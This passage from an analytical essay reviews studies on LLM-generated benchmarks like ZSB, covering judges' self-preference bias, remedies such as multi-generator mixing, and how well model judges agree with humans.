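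Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ZSB with models from 2026, but work on related methods gives some indirect evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested newer judges on several sets of paired answers. On MT-Bench, where the aim is to match human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 all agreed with people on about 85% of the comparisons without ties, not far above the 80% or more that strong judges reached in 2023. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Gemini and Claude scored about 96% and DeepSeek 79%. Better judges may therefore help more with catching errors than with predicting how people vote, which is what pairwise accuracy against Chatbot Arena measures.

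The choice of generator may also matter less among strong models. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a test for judges generated with GPT-5.5, and a smaller version generated later with Claude Opus 4.7. The ranking of the 21 judges did not change materially between the two, except for the positions of the generators themselves.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), by three of ZSB's four creators, applies the same idea to therapy conversations. One model played a patient, 12 others were tested as the therapist, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge. In a separate check with four psychologists, the judge agreed with each of them on 56 to 77% of comparisons between systems, about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other (53 to 76%). Replacing the judge with GPT-5 changed the order of 9% of the 66 pairs of systems, and replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 14%, even though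 the judges were strong models with detailed scoring guidelines written by experts.

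## Can it be trusted where there is no human ranking to check it?

Pombal and colleagues could test ZSB only on tasks that already had human rankings, but the method is most useful for tasks that have none. A developer comparing chatbots in English can look at Arena, but someone who needs a test of legal translation into Icelandic has no human ranking to compare with ZSB's, and must assume that the agreement found on other tasks carries over.

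Pombal and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could misuse automated evaluation to claim superiority without proper validation. They want their benchmarks to "complement, not replace" careful human evaluation and real-world testing. But the people with the most reason to use ZSB often cannot afford careful human evaluation.

### IF-MT, a test without a human ranking

ZSB's four creators soon used the method this way themselves. In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) presented translation models that are also meant to follow general instructions. They knew of no benchmark that tested both skills together, so they built one with ZSB and called it IF-MT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote English texts, each with two to four instructions for translating it into Chinese or Latin American Spanish. The instructions had to be verifiable, for example to change the format of dates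 or use a given glossary. COMET-22, an established metric, scored the translations, and Claude scored how well each system had followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 6.

The paper's main table is labelled English–Chinese, but the text places the Chinese results in the appendix, where a table with the same label has different scores. The main table therefore probably shows the Spanish results.

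| System | Instructions (probably Spanish) | Translation (probably Spanish) | Instructions (Chinese) | Translation (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.81 | 89.35 | 5.50 | 89.96 |
| Tower+ 72B | 5.55 | 88.95 | 4.93 | 89.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.49 | 88.79 | 5.07 | 89.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.38 | 88.13 | 4.89 | 88.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.07 | 88.51 | 4.06 | 88.94 |
| Tower+ 9B | 4.85 | 88.51 | 4.02 | 89.42 |
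| Tower-v2 70B | 3.14 | 87.82 | 2.38 | 88.25 |

Rei and colleagues write that Tower+ 72B beats all other open models on both measures. That is true in the main table, but Qwen2.5 72B followed instructions better in Chinese. They also write that Tower+ 9B outperforms Gemma 2 on IF-MT, although Gemma 2 9B scored higher on instruction following in both languages.

Tower+'s large improvement over the older Tower-v2 is believable because it also appears on IFEval (89.0% against 51.2%), where a program checks the answers. Its lead of 0.06 points over Qwen is harder to trust, because Rei and colleagues give no human ranking or margin of error for it. They had also trained Tower+ to follow instructions like those in this test while translating, including changing date formats, which may help it more on this test than on others.

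The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the IF-MT results because they expected the test to overestimate it. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed a model that had beaten GPT-4o, the IF-MT winner, on both IFEval and M-ArenaHard.

### Three benchmarks with three winners

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured how much a model gains from writing and marking its own test. They adapted ZSB's prompts and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote a text scored all three translations of it.

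For each text, the scores put the three systems in order, with 1 as the best rank. Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as

its average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks.

A negative number means the model does better on its own benchmark than on the others. The average ranks across the four languages were as follows.

| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
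|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is

1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

The figure is −0.294 for GPT and −0.261 for Gemini. Without ties, the ranks in each column would add up to 6. They add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so ties must have been common, and half a rank is a large difference.

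Each model comes first on the benchmark it made, so someone choosing between the three would get three different answers. But the rankings are consistent if each benchmark's maker is left out. GPT is ahead of Claude on Gemini's benchmark, Gemini is ahead of Claude on GPT's, and Gemini is ahead of GPT on Claude's. Together these give the order Gemini, GPT, Claude, though two of the three gaps are smaller than 0.05.

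The main weakness of this measure is that it relies on the other models' judgments, because Xu and colleagues had no human ranking of these translations. If a model really was the best and its rivals underrated it, it would also have a negative score. That could explain the result for one model but not for all three, because they cannot all be the best. The size of each model's bias is less certain. When GPT's benchmark moves GPT up, it moves Claude down, so part of Claude's −0.550 may come from its rivals' bias toward themselves.

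### Is the problem in the writing or the judging?

Xu and colleagues separated the models' two roles, writing the tests and marking them. They had MetricX, a translation metric from Google, score translations of texts the models had written, and they had the models judge translations of texts that people had written.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
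| People write, model judges | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. All three models were more biased when they both wrote and judged the texts than when they only wrote them. But Gemini and GPT were most biased when they only judged. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it suggests that judging is the larger source of bias. If so, replacing the judge should help more than replacing the generator.

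Some of the bias in writing may come from asking for a text and a reference translation together, as ZSB does. This seems to steer a model toward texts it can translate. MetricX's error score for Gemini's Bemba texts was 2.73 when Gemini also wrote references, but 8.49 when it wrote only the texts. But leaving out the references did not solve the problem. Claude's self-bias in Bemba was −0.617 with them and −0.763 without.

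The models also repeated themselves in languages they handled poorly, even though ZSB randomly varies topics and styles. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's contained long runs of repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini still translated it into a coherent sentence about what phones are for.

Such repairs were rare. Gemini left the repetition in 90.4% of its translations of these Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% for each rival. Claude wrote no texts of this kind but still had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and marked the test, so repetition cannot be the main explanation.

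### Where self-bias is weaker

Self-bias nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.15 to 0.14, when the models wrote the source texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with ZSB's chat prompts. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.005 in English and −0.180 in Bemba.

Self-bias in chat is reported to be near zero for English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. Self-bias can therefore occur even in widely used languages.

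In translation from Chinese to English, the scores were so high that the benchmarks could hardly separate the models. GPT's benchmark gave GPT 5.987 out of 6 and Claude 5.986. Xu and colleagues consider such differences negligible, and I agree that they show no meaningful difference in quality. But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and each model still came first on its own benchmark.

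These results are a problem for ZSB because it could be most useful for languages with few existing tests. Open models may not solve the problem either. In preliminary experiments, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B failed to write good test material in the low-resource languages.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues suggest generating four times as many texts as needed and keeping those least similar to the model's other texts. They compared the 50 most varied texts with the 50 most repetitive ones and with a random 50. When MetricX did the scoring, Claude's self-bias went from −0.205 on the repetitive texts to 0.045 on the varied ones, and the other two models improved by 0.07 and 0.10. (The paper describes Claude's improvement as the most modest, but its own figures show the largest.)

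The filter helped much less when the models also judged, because more varied texts do little to correct a judge's preference for its own translations. Compared with the random selection a user would otherwise have, the filter reduced Gemini's self-bias from −0.342 to −0.250, but Claude's only from −0.616 to −0.600. GPT's worsened slightly, from −0.256 to −0.265.

ZSB did better when the generators were not among the models being ranked. Gemini, GPT and Claude each built a Bemba benchmark for the three weaker open models, and all three benchmarks put Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen last. GPT gave Qwen lower scores than the others did, but the order was the same. This agreement doesn't prove that people would rank the models the same way, since the three strong models may all miss the same flaws, but it does support the common practice of using a strong model to compare weaker ones.

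### Did Claude favor itself in the original paper?

ZSB's main chat results are safe from direct self-bias, because none of the 22 chat systems was a Claude model. The ablations are less protected, because in some of them Qwen2.5 72B was the generator and judge as well as one of the systems under test.

Favoritism would barely change pairwise accuracy in that case. Voters ranked Qwen2.5 72B third in English, so moving it to first would reverse only 2 of the 231 pairs, or 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. A benchmark can therefore agree well with people overall and still misrank the model that made it.

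In translation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the tests, judged the answers and was also one of the systems being ranked. In a language pair with all seven systems, 6 of the 21 comparisons involve it. A caption in the appendix explains how to read each system's standing in the human ranking and in ZSB's, but the table contains only check marks, so the paper doesn't show whether Claude did better under ZSB than with the professional evaluators.

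For images, voters ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet third and ZSB ranked it fourth. Of the three older Claude models, Claude 3 Opus stayed seventh, Claude 3 Sonnet rose from tenth to ninth, and Claude 3 Haiku rose from twelfth to tenth. Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku each gained one place because Llama 3.2 90B fell from above them to last, and Haiku also overtook one other system. There is no clear sign of favoritism in these ranks, though the judge may have favored Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still ranked it lower than voters did.

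### Using several models

Comparing models' results with those on human-written tests avoids the main weakness of Xu and colleagues' measure. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SILENCER* for BenchMaker, which writes questions with fixed answers. To measure self-bias, they divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written test. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A self-bias of 0.10 would make an exactly average model look 10% better than average.

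Yuan and colleagues traced this advantage to wrong answer keys, the choice of subject matter and the style of the questions. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it in the test, and so gets a point for a wrong answer. ZSB's judge could favor its own model in a similar way, by accepting a false claim that it would have made itself.

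Their remedy, Silencer, uses several generators, which pool ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys. The combined test then gives more weight to generators whose results agree with those of the whole group. In mathematics, self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.014, and the correlation with the human-written test rose from 0.786 to 0.939.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests. Correcting individual questions lowered it only to 0.100, while combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. That would add little to the cost of a ZSB test set. However, Yuan and colleagues tested Silencer only on questions with fixed answers, so its benefit for open-ended questions is unproven.

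Another possible remedy is to use more precise criteria, which leave the judge less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), who created ZSB with Guerreiro, tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that answer yes or no to separate criteria. They began with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For criteria that an answer failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

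With code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error when judging its own answers, though such errors were rare because it judged 97% of the criteria correctly. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups of similarly difficult cases, which suggests that the bias isn't just a result of GPT-5's failures being harder to spot. On IFEval the bias was much weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

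The bias also affected scores on HealthBench, a medical chat test with more subjective criteria. After allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did. The small Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves.

Two of the findings are useful for ZSB. On IFEval, judges favored their own answers much more when they chose between two answers than when they scored each one separately. This is a better argument for direct assessment than the small differences in accuracy in the ZSB paper. A committee of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and was at least as accurate as its individual members. If the generator and judge are among the systems to be ranked, the safest course is to leave them out of the ranking, as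 Rei and colleagues did.

### Judges on unfamiliar tasks

Even an impartial judge may be bad at a particular task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi, Martins and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one set of instruction-following judgments, 0.01 on medical safety and −0.24 on one set of safety ratings. On that last set, individual people also agreed poorly with the combined human verdict (0.27), so the task itself was part of the problem.

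The judges also agreed more with ordinary people than with experts when they gave graded scores. This is a concern for anyone using ZSB in a specialised field, because its chat results were checked against the votes of ordinary visitors to Arena. ZSB's lower agreement with professional evaluators in translation fits the same pattern, though chat and translation differ in many other ways.

These models are from 2024, and today's judges are better. A judge that often disagrees with humans on single answers can still rank models well over 500 questions, unless its errors are systematic. But nobody can tell from the judge's scores alone whether they are, so Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgments on each new task.

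Such a check can be much smaller than a full human ranking. For MindEval, a test of therapy conversations, Pombal and colleagues collected 240 ratings from four psychologists on conversations with three systems, then used the judge to rank 12 systems. One psychologist agreed only weakly with the other three (a Kendall's tau of 0.12 to 0.16), so checking against a single expert could have been misleading.
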